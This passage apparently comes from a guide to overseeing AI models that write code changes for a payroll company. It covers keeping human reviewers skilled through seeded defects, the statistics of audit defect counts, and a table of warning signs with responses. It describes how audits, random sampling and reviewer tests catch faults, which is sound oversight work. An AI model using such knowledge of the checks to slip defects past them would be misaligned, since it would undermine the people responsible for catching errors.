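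At the rates assumed in the budget above, reviewers could get too little practice at finding serious defects. Each reviewer would find one in a critical change about once every 18 working days, and in an audit once every 50. Seeded defects can provide more practice. A junior and a senior reviewer could also audit the same change separately and then compare notes, which takes ten extra minutes of the junior's time. The team can test reviewers a few times a year on comparable seeded defects, without AI help, to find out whether their skills are declining.

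### Warning signs

Some bad weeks will happen by chance. The payroll company's auditors can expect to find about four serious defects in 20 working days. If nothing had changed, they would find nine or more in only about 2% of such periods, so a count that high is a good reason to investigate.

| Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Auditors find many more defects than usual | Move the affected kinds of change up a tier until the team finds the cause |
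| Users report serious defects, but audits stay clean | Use seeded defects to measure what auditors miss, and check that the audits are random |
| Critical changes arrive faster than people can review them | Limit how many the models may submit, instead of giving each one less time |
| A growing share of changes lands in the lowest tier | Have someone who doesn't know the original tiers sort a random sample again |
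| Reviewers approve critical changes much faster than before | Test them with seeded defects and reduce their load if they miss more |
| A rollback fails or takes too long | Treat similar changes as hard to undo until a practice rollback works |
| The author model or AI reviewer changes | Repeat the tests with known defects and start a new count of clean audits |
| Nobody can explain how a critical part of the program works | Pause new features there while someone learns it, and have the models simplify the code if necessary |
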